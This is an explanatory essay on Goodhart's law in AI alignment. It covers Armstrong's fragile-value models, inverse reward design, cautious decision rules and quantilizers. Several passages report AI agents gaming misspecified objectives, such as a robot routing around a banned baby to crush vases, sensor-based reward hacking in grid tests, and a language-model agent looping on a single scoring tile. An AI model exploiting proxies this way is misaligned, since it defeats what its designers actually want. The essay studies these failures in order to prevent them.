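They also had to choose how a correction should satisfy the inequality, since it can either raise the score of the preferred behavior or lower the score of the other. They favor lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking come from proxies that give too much credit to some behavior. In the example, this corresponds to a prior in which the gap is 0 at the default policy and −15 at the maximum, instead of 15 and 0. On benchmark tasks designed to bring out reward hacking, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. The answers came from a simulated judge that followed a standard formula for noisy preferences, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles people's mistakes. The method also needs examples of what the proxy-maximizing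 policy does, whereas a factory's owners can know Armstrong's fact before the policy runs. They could get the examples from a simulator, if it were accurate enough, but not by letting the agent take over the world's metal.

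## How can a utility function itself say that value is fragile?

Armstrong's fact compares two policies, so the agent has to guess what happens between them. Designers often also know why the extreme is bad. For instance, it may sacrifice an indispensable feature, such as beauty when utility is happiness times beauty. If such features are indispensable under every candidate utility function in the prior, the extreme always scores badly, and designers don't have to rank particular policies for the agent.

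In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that losing a single dimension of human value can leave the future worthless, and that this is true of more than one dimension, though not all. He imagines a mind that has almost the whole specification of human value but lacks boredom, our dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimized experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not want the discovery or the friend.

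### A thousand things that might matter

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* illustrates the idea with a model small enough to solve. The model has 1,005 variables, which start at zero and can't go negative. People care about five of them, and the agent knows which five. They also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. The agent has 1,000 units to invest, and a variable's value is the square root of the amount invested in it. The first 100 units invested in a variable raise it to 10, and the next 100 add only about 4.

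Armstrong gives the agent three targets in turn. When the target is the mean of the five known variables, the agent invests 200 units in each, which raises them to about 14.1, and leaves the other 1,000 variables at zero.

The second target is the mean of all 105 variables that people care about. The agent can't compute this mean, but it can compute its expected value, which gives each known variable a weight of 1 and each unknown one a weight of 0.1. The agent gains by moving money between variables until an extra unit of money would add the same expected value wherever it was spent. With square-root returns, this happens when each variable's level is proportional to its weight. The known variables end at about 8.2 and the unknown ones at about 0.82. Each known variable receives 100 times as much money as each unknown one, but there are so many unknown variables that together they receive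 two-thirds of the budget.

The third target is the minimum of the 105, so how well off people are depends only on their worst-served concern. The agent now raises all 1,005 variables to the same level, just under 1. Leaving out one unknown variable would save about a thousandth of its budget, enough to raise the others by 0.05%, but would create a one in ten chance that the minimum is zero.

### When some of them are expensive

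The second and third targets differ more when some variables need more investment than others. Armstrong makes between 1 and 99 of the unknown variables "stiff" and describes a stiff variable as needing 40 times the investment to reach the same value. Under that description, an agent with the minimum as its target would keep all variables level even with only one stiff variable. However, he reports that it does so only once there are about 40. His result fits a different rule, in which a stiff variable's value is the square root of the investment, divided by 40, so that reaching a given level takes 1,600 times the investment. Under that rule, 40 stiff variables lead to the following levels.

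| Target | Known variables | Ordinary unknown variables | Stiff variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 5 known | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected mean of all 105 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.0005 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

An agent that maximizes the expected mean practically gives up on the stiff variables, although people probably care about four or so of them. Its score falls only from about 1.17 to 1.13 as the number of stiff variables rises from 1 to 99. (Armstrong reports 0.13 and 0.12, which don't fit a mean over 105 variables.) If it maximizes the minimum instead, the agent brings every variable to the same level, √(1000/64,965) or about 0.12, and uses 98.5% of its budget on the 40 stiff variables.

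It doesn't do this when there are only a few of them.

| Stiff variables | Chance that at least one matters | Level of the stiff variables | Level of all others | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 99 | nearly 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With one stiff variable, the agent spends less than 1% of its budget on it and gambles that nobody cares about it. The gamble gets worse as the number of stiff variables rises, and with 39 or more the agent stops gambling. Armstrong writes that this behavior "does not feel Goodharty at all". The agent is still an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, because the minimum is taken within each candidate utility, across the things people care about. Taking a minimum across the candidate utilities is a different proposal,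 which changes the decision rule.

Defining utility as the minimum of the variables is a claim about what people value, and it can be false. Suppose there are 40 stiff variables and what people care about adds up. An agent that maximizes the expected minimum then achieves an average of 0.12, when it could have achieved 1.15. If the minimum is correct instead, an agent that maximizes the expected mean achieves an expected minimum of 0.012, when it could have achieved 0.12. Either mistake loses about nine-tenths of the attainable value. Neither leaves people worse off than at the start, but only because no variable in the model can fall below its starting level.

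### A softer minimum

Armstrong adds that the strict minimum isn't essential. A soft minimum, which gives the lowest features the most weight without ignoring the others, would let the agent accept less conservative trade-offs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a paper about goals that ordinary reward signals can't express, gives a formula for a soft maximum and notes that a soft minimum works similarly. Reversing the signs in the exponents gives

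soft minimum = (x₁e^(−αx₁) + x₂e^(−αx₂) + …) / (e^(−αx₁) + e^(−αx₂) + …),

where the x's are the levels of the features and α sets how sharp the minimum is. For two features at 2 and 10, the result is 6, the plain average, when α is 0. It is about 4.5 when α is 0.1, and very nearly 2 when α is 1.

This version can score an outcome higher when one feature gets worse and the other doesn't improve, which matters for an agent that optimizes hard. With α at 0.25, the pair 2 and 10 scores about 2.95, while 2 and 7 scores about 3.11, so the agent would reduce the better feature. This happens because a feature loses weight as it rises, which moves the average toward the low one. Another common version, −(1/α) times the logarithm of the average of the e^(−αx) terms, always rises when any feature rises.

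Researchers who train AI systems on several objectives at once use both hard and soft minimums. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) warns that maximizing the lowest reward can make a system overly conservative, and describes a soft alternative with an adjustable temperature that plays the same role as α. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose soft minimums specifically for human values. They start from loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and consider conflicts within one person's values as well as between people.

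A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggested that if the best utility function is a soft minimum of some of the features, the best approximation to it is a soft minimum of all of them with different weights. Something similar happens in Armstrong's model even with a strict minimum, because the agent's uncertainty about which variables matter softens it. If the five known variables are at least as high as the rest, the expected minimum equals 0.1 times the lowest unknown variable, plus about 0.09 times the second lowest, and so on with shrinking weights. The lowest seven have just over half the total weight.

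### Valuable, necessary and dangerous variables

A strict minimum makes every feature indispensable, which is more than Yudkowsky claimed. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* builds a utility that treats features differently by sorting them into three groups. Valuable variables add up, and people would give up some of one for more of another. Necessary variables, such as the existence of conscious minds, have to stay above zero or the valuable ones count for nothing. Dangerous variables do little while they are positive but become disastrous when they go negative, and Armstrong's example is suffering. If the a's are valuable, the b's necessary and the c's dangerous, one candidate utility is

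U = (a₁ + a₂ + …) × H(b₁) × H(b₂) × … − (e^(−c₁) + e^(−c₂) + …),

where H(b) is 1 if b is above zero and 0 otherwise. A single lost necessary variable multiplies the whole first bracket by zero. In the last bracket, a dangerous variable costs 1 point at zero, about 0.14 points at 2 and about 148 points at −5.

The agent knows how many of the variables listed in each group really belong there (n₁ of N₁ valuable, n₂ of N₂ necessary and n₃ of N₃ dangerous), but not which ones. If it treats every possible selection as equally probable and averages the resulting utilities, each variable listed as valuable keeps a fraction n₁/N₁ of its weight, and each one listed as dangerous keeps n₃/N₃. Losing one variable listed as necessary then multiplies the first bracket by 1 − n₂/N₂ instead of by zero.

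Suppose the school's agent knows that two of four subjects matter, that one of curiosity, friendship, sleep and play is necessary, and that one of mood and health is dangerous. It doesn't know which ones. Its expected utility is half the subject total, reduced by a quarter if curiosity is lost, minus half the sum of the mood and health penalties. The numbers are invented, and health stays at 2 throughout.

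| Timetable | Subject total | Curiosity | Mood | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 40 | kept | 2 | 19.9 |
| Heavy drill | 60 | lost | 2 | 22.4 |
| Heavy drill, miserable pupils | 60 | lost | −3 | 12.4 |

In the second row, the agent accepts a one in four chance that it has destroyed everything the school is for, because the subject total has risen by half, more than the one-third rise needed to offset that risk. In the third row, the pupils' mood keeps the agent from going ahead.

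Armstrong argues that designers can be imprecise about the numbers n₁, n₂ and n₃, since mistakes in them only rescale parts of the utility. This is plausible for the exponential penalty, which soon outgrows any constant factor, but less reassuring for the necessary variables. If two of the four variables were necessary instead of one, heavy drill with contented pupils would score 14.9 and the agent would keep the old timetable.

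The function H has a weakness too. It treats a necessary variable that is barely above zero as fully present, so the agent could cut curiosity to almost nothing without penalty. Armstrong offers a version that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the variable does, so a variable at 0.1 reduces the first bracket by nine-tenths.

A variable can belong to more than one group. If happiness and sadness lie on one scale, that scale can count as a valuable variable in ordinary conditions and also, when measured from some critical level, as a dangerous one. To keep a variable within a range, designers can list its distance from each limit as a dangerous variable. For a classroom that should stay between 18 and 24 degrees, the two distances are t − 18 and 24 − t, where t is the temperature. The penalties total about 0.1 at 21 degrees and about 55 at 28 degrees.

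### What the designer must know in advance

This approach works only if the designers have a list of variables and know the direction and correct group for each. Armstrong acknowledges that putting a variable in the wrong group brings the Goodhart problem back.

The variables in the 2018 model could only go up, and Armstrong asks there what to do about a variable that people may want either high or low. If it is valuable and both directions are equally probable, the two possibilities cancel, as opposite gaps do, and the agent may push the variable to any level in pursuit of something else. The method for ranges offers a partial remedy. Designers can list both the variable's change from its present level and the opposite of that change as dangerous. The combined penalty, e^(−c) + e^(c), is lowest when nothing changes, so the agent tends to leave the variable alone, even when people would have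 welcomed a change.

Armstrong treats listing the variables as the hard part. The 2018 model assumes that designers have the list, and he wonders what they would do without it. He suggests processes that examine human minds to find which variables matter and where to look for new ones, but admits that this "may be a challenge". A target that mentions only world GDP and human survival, for example, leaves out happiness. In 2021 he gives such missing variables as the reason for working on what he calls model splintering, so that a system can add variables as its power and knowledge grow.

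Some of what designers know isn't in the form of variables. Armstrong considers coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI system should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. He has criticisms of the proposal and would like to add them as uncertainty, but he can't see how to turn them into a compact utility function. He also expects that people would think of more objections given time, so the system would need some way of looking for them.

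Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people can't list everything they care about, and examine an approach that doesn't require a list. If an agent keeps every omitted feature at its present level, and its proxy is U with those features fixed at those levels, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in U. They caution that holding a large and unknown set of features constant is itself difficult.

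One commenter on the 2018 post asked about people who notice where the agent invests and divert the proceeds to themselves, and about values that change over time. Armstrong replied that the model doesn't handle either. The same commenter objected that real variables depend on one another, as when producing more energy means fewer forests. Armstrong answered that the shared budget captures some of this. Another commenter worried that heavy optimization would change how the variables relate to what people want. Armstrong replied that an agent whose utility included the expectation of such a change would behave more conservatively.

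Another commenter called the length of the list a fatal problem, suspecting without proof that there are too many variables for any agent to take into account while optimizing. The agent in Armstrong's model doesn't have to go through all of the roughly 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 variables out of 1,000. It can sort the variables by level and apply the shrinking weights, and the 2021 mixture also reduces to a short formula. Both shortcuts depend on treating every selection as equally probable. A real agent would have to handle unequal and related probabilities, and predict what each policy does to every variable on the list.

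## What if the agent treats its instructions as evidence from fallible people?

The mixtures of valuable, necessary and dangerous variables depend on a list of those variables, and any list that people write will leave something out. An agent could allow for this by treating whatever its designers write as the work of people who forget things. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems meeting an objective in ways that researchers did not intend, notes that most developers have already learned to expect loopholes in a reward function, the score that an agent collects as it acts. It recommends distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

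### The baby and the vases

In his 2019 post on the closest unblocked strategy, Armstrong contrasts telling an agent "avoid X" with telling it "I am telling you to avoid X". The first only adds a penalty for X to the proxy V. The second tells the agent that a person with limited foresight noticed X and objected to it, so the agent can consider which true utilities would lead such a person to object. Suppose parents complain about 5 a.m. starts and the school adds a penalty for lessons before eight. A timetable agent that takes the penalty literally may schedule lessons until eleven at night. If it treats the complaint as evidence, it should suspect that the parents care about sleep.

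In Armstrong's own example, a robot on a grid has to reach a square with a flag and loses 1 point for each turn it isn't there. With only that goal, it runs over a baby. The designers add a 100-point penalty for running over babies, and the robot changes its route just enough to miss the baby but crushes some vases, which people also valued. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the action most similar to the forbidden one among those the prohibition doesn't cover.

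In the next version, the robot treats the baby as one example of the things it should not crush. The grid now contains six types of object whose value the robot doesn't know. From other objects that people have labelled by hand, it estimates that people value about one in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. Crushing an unknown object therefore loses an expected 10 × 1/6, or about 1.7 points. The best route takes nine turns and crushes two objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6 ≈ −12.3.

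The prohibition suggests that other valuable things exist, but it could not have produced the figure of one in six by itself. That figure came from the labelled examples and a rule for extrapolating from them. Armstrong compares this extrapolation to an image classifier, which treats photos of dogs as examples of a wider concept and not as its definition.

### When the designers are overconfident

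The quality of the robot's route depends on how accurate its estimate of one in six is. Armstrong expects designers to set such numbers too low, because people are much better at seeing afterwards that the robot should have spared a vase than at listing in advance everything it should spare. He compares this to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they try to allow for that tendency. The usual remedy is to look at how long similar projects took.

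In his example, people with hindsight value one object in three, but they start with an estimate of one in twelve. After the robot crushes too many objects, they raise the estimate to one in nine, and after repeated reminders that they underestimate, they raise it to one in six and stop. The robot can see that they are still underestimating, so it raises the estimate to one in three itself and takes a route that crushes only one object. The table uses 11 turns for this safer route, an assumption that fits the choices Armstrong describes.

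| Share of objects that people value | Average cost of crushing one | 9 turns, two crushed | 11 turns, one crushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 0.8 | −10.7 | −11.8 |
| 1 in 9 | 1.1 | −11.2 | −12.1 |
| 1 in 6 | 1.7 | −12.3 | −12.7 |
| 1 in 3 | 3.3 | −15.7 | −14.3 |

The safer route becomes better when the share passes one in five. The designers corrected themselves twice, each time in the right direction, but neither correction would have changed what the robot did. If the robot learned that people valued even more of the objects, or valued some of them more highly, it would take the longest route and crush nothing.

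This kind of learning depends on complaints about objects the robot has already crushed. That is tolerable for vases, but the owners of a nail factory can't revise their estimate after the agent has taken over the world's metal. The robot would have to learn from small mistakes how people err, and assume that they err in the same way about large ones. A commenter on the post proposed giving the system labelled examples with a probability on each label, and letting it request the most informative labels. Armstrong agreed that this could work, but said he was most worried about human errors when conditions change.

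### Inverse reward design

Two years earlier, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had turned a similar idea into a calculation in *Inverse Reward Design*. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass. When deployed, the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention.

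They treat Alice's reward as an observation about what she wants, and they interpret it in the context in which she wrote it. Their assumption is that a designer is likely to write a reward to the extent that it leads to good results, by her true utility, in the training environment. Let U(V, M) be the expected true utility of what the robot would do in the training environment M if it maximized V. The probability that a designer whose true utility is U writes V is then

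P(V | U, M) = e^(β·U(V, M)) / Z(U),

where Z(U) is the sum of the same expression over all the rewards that she could have written. The number β measures how good the robot takes her to be at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule,

P(U | V, M) is proportional to P(V | U, M) × P(U).

In an example with invented numbers, Alice can write a reward that penalizes crossing grass or one that ignores it. With the penalty, the robot goes around the lawn, which scores 7 whether or not she minds it crossing grass. Without the penalty, the robot cuts across, which scores 9 if she doesn't mind and 5 if she does. Before reading her reward, the robot gives each possibility a 50% probability. If she writes the penalty and β is 1, the probability that she minds rises to 88%. If β is 0.5, it rises to 73%, and if β is 0, her choice of reward is random and the probability stays at 50%.

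The calculation gives a different result for lava. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that crossing lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 points to Alice. The training map has no lava, so any given reward she could have written leads to the same true utility under all three possibilities. Her reward therefore carries no information about lava, and each possibility keeps its probability of one third. A robot that takes the reward literally treats lava as harmless because the reward has no penalty for it.

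The sum Z(U) is hard to compute because each term requires working out how the robot would behave under a different reward. One of the paper's approximations avoids this by having the robot work out how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's reward, then reason as if she had demonstrated that behavior β times.

### What kept the robot out of the lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their experiments on small grid maps and counted the runs in which the robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, inverse reward design reliably kept it out of lava, and it did much better than a robot that maximized the stated reward.

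They also tested a case of reward hacking, with two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The stated reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

Two harder versions removed the lava indicator and instead described each square to the robot with 50 numbers that varied with the terrain. The robot still avoided lava when the reward was fitted directly to those numbers. When the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

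Inference alone would not have produced these results. Lava's average value across the three possibilities above is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected utility drives through it whenever that is shorter, just as a robot that takes its instructions literally does. The opposite possibilities cancel, as opposite gaps did in *All I know is Goodhart*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this and used a version of the minimum rule instead. Their robot samples candidate utilities from its updated probabilities and chooses the path whose worst score among them is best. If crossing lava saves 2 points, the worst case for crossing is −8, so the robot goes around.

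They found that taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than choosing a single worst candidate for the whole path, probably because it doesn't need any single sampled candidate to be pessimistic about every terrain. The rule also depends on where each candidate's zero lies. If designers set the scales so that some action scores 0 under every candidate, the robot chooses that action unless another beats it under all of them. Of the reference points they compared, the average behavior in training worked best. They attributed this to the similarity of the training and test maps.

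*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, contains a similar test. The agent knows the reward of every square except one, for which it has a normal prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 10. If it plans with average rewards, going through the unknown square is worth 8.0 and avoiding it is worth 5.2, so it goes through. If it scores each path by the average minus two standard deviations, the value of going through falls to 2.7 and it avoids the square.

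Armstrong's grid robot maximizes expected utility but is still cautious. An unknown object is either worthless or harmful to crush, and the robot gives no weight to the possibility that people would like it crushed. The expected value of crushing it is therefore negative. Alice's robot would also be cautious if its prior reflected the designer's knowledge that driving over strange terrain does harm more often than good. For example, if the possible values of lava were −10, 0 and +1, all equally likely, the average would be −3 and the robot would avoid lava without the minimum rule. The worst-case planner doesn't need that knowledge, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

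### Modelling how people get it wrong

In inverse reward design, engineers choose β and assume that designers' mistakes are random, but Armstrong's designers err in the same direction every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and treats these rewards as independent observations of one true reward. This makes the robot's estimates more precise if the mistakes are independent. But if the designer has a blind spot and makes the same mistake in ten environments, the robot counts it as ten independent pieces of evidence.

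*Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces wrong rewards to the designer's false beliefs about the agent and limited ability to predict a reward's consequences. It uses those causes to choose questions that recover the designer's original intent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against the set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This removes the need to model the designer, but someone still has to judge how strong the correlation is.

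Language models offer another way to model the people giving instructions, because they have learned from text how people use words. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. Current models make many inferences like this unaided. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models from three families used context to fill in details missing from building instructions in 89% to 98% of cases. When feedback indicated that another speaker meant such instructions literally, Claude still chose the contextual reading 92% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%, so the models adapted only partly to a particular speaker's habits.

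They do worse when the instruction is based on a mistake, which is the case that matters most for a misspecified goal. *XYBench* (2026) contains 8,115 such requests, such as asking how to hammer in a screw when the real need is to fasten something. The models tested mostly failed to respond to the underlying need.

The same ability matters when a model receives a score instead of a written instruction. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put models on a small race track that awards points for stepping on arrow tiles, without describing the objective. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove laps, as the track's designers intended. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow.

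### An error with probability zero

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, asked whether the designers would encode a probability distribution over U, one over the gap W (which amounts to the same thing) or something else. Dai also asked a harder question, which was how the agent could ever deduce that the designers were wrong if some kind of computation is in fact terrible, but they gave it a value of 0 in V and included no uncertainty about it. The agent would then give every other value a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by the likelihood of the evidence, so no evidence could raise those probabilities above zero.

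Armstrong replied that this part of his post was "more aspirational". He said that what he had called uncertainty was closer to the fuzziness of a concept, which remains even when the agent knows everything about the universe and human brains. Dai answered that an agent that never resolves the fuzziness might waste resources forever on values that people don't have. Neither of them explains in this exchange how the agent would discover the terrible computation.

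The post proposes that the agent have a "maximal model" that covers all the ways people might be uncertain. Armstrong's examples show how much such a model would have to cover. People might be content as long as one object of each type survives, or value some objects only in pairs. Designers today can tell an agent that human value is fragile and estimate how complex it is, but before anyone had thought of this, they would not have known there was anything to estimate. Armstrong expects the agent to spot some such patterns by itself, but allows that some human uncertainty may not fit in any model of this kind.

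*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a partial answer for robots. In one example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm that is carrying a cup closer to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives involves distance from the table. Like inverse reward design, the method uses a number β for how closely people's actions follow their goals, but here the robot estimates β along with the objective. If β comes out low for every candidate, the robot infers that none of them explains the pushes well and learns little from them.

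The timetable agent shows why this helps. Suppose it has two equally probable candidates, that parents care about marks or that they care about music. Parents can keep or cancel each 7 a.m. lesson. Cancelling a lesson scores 3 points lower than keeping it under the marks candidate and 2 points lower under the music candidate, and parents cancel five lessons in a row. With β fixed at 1, the agent becomes about 100 to 1 sure that the parents care about music, only because the cancellations are less improbable under music than under marks. If the agent can also consider β = 0, where parents' choices have nothing to do with either candidate, the evidence favors that explanation over music by about 1,300 to 1. The agent can then tell that its candidates are missing something, although it still doesn't know that the children are tired.

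Bobu and colleagues tested the method only on motion planning with few candidate objectives. A more basic limitation, which they also describe, is that the robot's candidates may explain a person's behavior fairly well even when the person wants something that isn't among them. This happens more often with richer sets of candidates. If the timetable agent also considered that parents dislike the mathematics teacher, and she taught all the early lessons, that dislike would explain the parents' behavior and the agent would have no reason to doubt the explanation. The method also needs people to react, and they can't object to a harmful computation they haven't noticed.

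Knowing that something is missing is also easier than finding out what it is. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which presents an early version of the method, notes that a robot should ideally identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but that a single correction provides very little information for doing so. Language models can at least propose candidates. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the set of possible goals change during a conversation. A shopper may ask for cake ingredients and later mention that the cake is for twelve people and can't contain dairy. A language model proposes goals, drops the unlikely ones and ranks the rest by comparing them in pairs.

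A separate test of the ranking used 30 multiple-choice questions. The method chose correctly every time when the right answer was guaranteed to be among the 20 candidates. When the system had to generate its own candidates, accuracy fell to 33%, and the other methods did about as badly. These were short questions with known answers, and the candidates the system failed to generate were ordinary, whereas Dai's example concerns something the designers themselves never thought of.

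Another commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that adding candidates would be enough even then. An agent that keeps whichever model best predicts people's behavior will tend toward a microscopic simulation of a person, which contains no goals for the agent to serve. The commenter wanted the agent to judge models by criteria besides prediction, and called those criteria "as yet ill-defined".

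## Should the caution sit in the prior or in the decision rule?

An agent can't assign a probability to a mistake that nobody has thought of, so no prior over values can make it cautious about that mistake. Some researchers therefore put the caution in the decision rule, the procedure that turns the agent's scores into a choice. An agent with a cautious rule may hold the same beliefs as an expected-utility maximizer and still not choose the action with the highest expected score.

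### Choosing by the worst case

The minimum rule, which takes the action whose worst score is best, kept the robot out of the lava in the experiments on inverse reward design. If the candidate utilities are U₁, U₂ and so on, an agent that follows it chooses the action a that maximizes

μ(a) = min(U₁(a), U₂(a), …).

The school's timetable agent had two candidate utility functions, U₁ and U₂. Leaving the timetable alone scores 50 under both, so its μ is 50. Drilling all day scores 90 under U₁ and 10 under U₂, so its μ is 10. Some extra practice scores 70 and 60, so its μ is 60 and the agent chooses it. The agent ignores the probabilities, so it would make the same choice if it thought U₂ had a one in a million chance of being true. With the 90/10 prior, extra practice has an expected utility of 69, which is 13 points less than the 82 for drilling all day.

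The scales of the candidates matter as much here as they do in a mixture. Multiplying every U₂ score by ten made the 90/10 mixture more cautious, but it makes the minimum rule less cautious. Drilling then scores 90 and 100, so the rule ranks it above some extra practice, whose lowest score is 70.

### Armstrong's case for the mixture

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong compares μ with the mixture M on a utility function made of valuable, necessary and dangerous variables. The two treat dangerous variables alike, up to a constant factor. For valuable variables, M gives weight to all the listed ones, while μ counts only the lowest. Suppose that two of four school subjects matter, the agent doesn't know which, and the subjects are at 15, 15, 5 and 5. A change to 25, 25, 4 and 4 raises M from 20 to 29 but lowers μ, the sum of the two lowest subjects, from 10 to 8,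 so an agent that maximizes μ rejects it. Armstrong considers this a clear loss, because valuable variables are by definition ones that people would trade against each other.

In his most extreme case, he imagines a list of a trillion trillion variables, only one of which is really necessary. Under the mixture, losing any one variable multiplies the total of the valuable variables by 1 − 10⁻²⁴, which changes almost nothing. Under the minimum rule, the agent must behave as if every variable were necessary.

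The problem is worse if one of these variables has already been lost. Some candidate utility then gives the world a score of zero, so μ is zero regardless of the other variables. Suppose the valuable variables total a million, and the agent can take an action that cuts the total to 1 but has a one in a billion chance of restoring the lost variable. The lowest expected score rises from zero to a billionth, so the agent takes the action. It would do the same if the total were a trillion, so there is no limit to what it might give up.

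Armstrong's general argument is that anyone who prefers the minimum rule must have a reason, and that the reason is itself information. If designers fear that the mixture will go badly wrong in some situation, they can ask how bad that would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, then build the answers into the mixture. The school's designers might fear that an agent with the 90/10 prior will drill the children all day. If they think that under U₂ this would do lasting damage, the score of 10 in the table is too high. Once they lower it below −120, the average for drilling falls below 69 and the agent chooses some extra practice. Unlike an agent that follows the minimum rule, it can still accept a small risk for a large gain. If designers had theorems that limit how much harm the minimum rule can do, they could use those to build a better mixture too.

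He calls the argument "not fully proven" and admits that his comparison was a little unfair, because he built the mixture carefully but got μ by taking a hard minimum over the same functions. A better μ would need functions with realistic trade-offs, and choosing those is much the same work as building a mixture.

Game theory partly supports Armstrong. If there are finitely many candidates and the agent may randomize among its actions, whatever the minimum rule selects is also a best choice under some set of probabilities for the candidates. In the school example, those probabilities give U₂ 100%. But they depend on which actions are available, so there may be no single prior that reproduces the rule across many decisions, and they needn't resemble what anyone believes. Armstrong's claim is about the designers' actual beliefs. Judged by those beliefs, no rule can do better than maximizing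 expected utility, almost by definition. The dispute is over whether designers can write their beliefs down.

He concedes that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, in which case the cruder minimum rule would be safer in practice. An agent could in principle correct for that, but perhaps nobody can program it to allow for "the biases we have when estimating our own biases". He still thinks the mixture is likely to be safer, because the minimum rule's failures are definite and most of its advantages can be included in the mixture.

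### When an opponent chooses the unknowns

A commenter on the same post described a case where worst-case reasoning looks right. A vehicle must get from A to B, every route crosses places that might hold a landmine, and an opponent with a limited supply of mines wants to blow the vehicle up. If the driver can predict where the mines are, or even assign sound probabilities to their locations, minimizing expected risk works. Otherwise the driver has to look for the worst possible distribution of mines, because the opponent will have chosen that one.

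In a small version, the north road crosses one possible site and the south road crosses two. The opponent has one mine, which goes off half the time when a vehicle passes over it. A driver who thinks the three sites are equally likely estimates the risk as 1/6 on the north road and 1/3 on the south road, so always goes north. An opponent who foresees this puts the mine on the north road, and the real risk is 1/2. A driver who tosses a coin to choose the road faces a risk of 1/4 wherever the mine is.

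In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues more generally that the adversarial kind of Goodhart failure seems to call for randomizing, which the simple story about Bayesian uncertainty leaves out. He grants that this sort of game theory falls more or less within Bayesian thinking, and the driver example supports this. If she knows that her opponent will anticipate her, she can work out that always taking the same road carries a risk of 1/2 and flipping a coin a risk of 1/4, and choose the coin by maximizing expected utility. She assumes the worst because of what she knows about her opponent, much as Armstrong's argument requires.

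Randomizing the goal is different from randomizing the action. A commenter on Demski's post argued that choosing a metric at random and averaging several metrics should both help when a metric is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. The two methods are equivalent for an agent that maximizes its expected score. If the school picks at random, at the end of the year, which of two tests counts, the agent maximizes the average of the two, so the lottery amounts to another mixture.

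An agent that searches for the highest V favors the actions that V overrates. The effect is as though an opponent had put the errors there, even though human values don't change to thwart the agent.

### Picking at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, proposed a rule for this situation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of acting, such as that of a typical person. It ranks the actions by expected utility on the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. Leaving ties aside, the probability that it takes action a is

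P(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

Taylor's main result is that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent acted according to γ, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. This holds whatever the harm is and whichever actions cause it. For example, an agent told to reduce cancer rates might make people die of something else first. People rarely do that, so a quantilizer based on human behavior rarely will either.

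Suppose, with invented numbers, that teachers draw up 1,000 different timetables, all equally common, with expected marks spread evenly from 40 to 90. Each timetable is worth its expected mark, except that the one with the highest mark also does 1,000 points of harm.

| How the agent chooses | Average mark | Chance of the harmful timetable | Expected harm | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
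| As teachers do (q = 1) | 65 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 64 |
| From the top 20% | 85 | 1 in 200 | 5 | 80 |
| From the top 10% | 87.5 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| From the top 1% | 89.8 | 1 in 10 | 100 | −10.2 |
| Takes the highest mark | 90 | certain | 1,000 | −910 |

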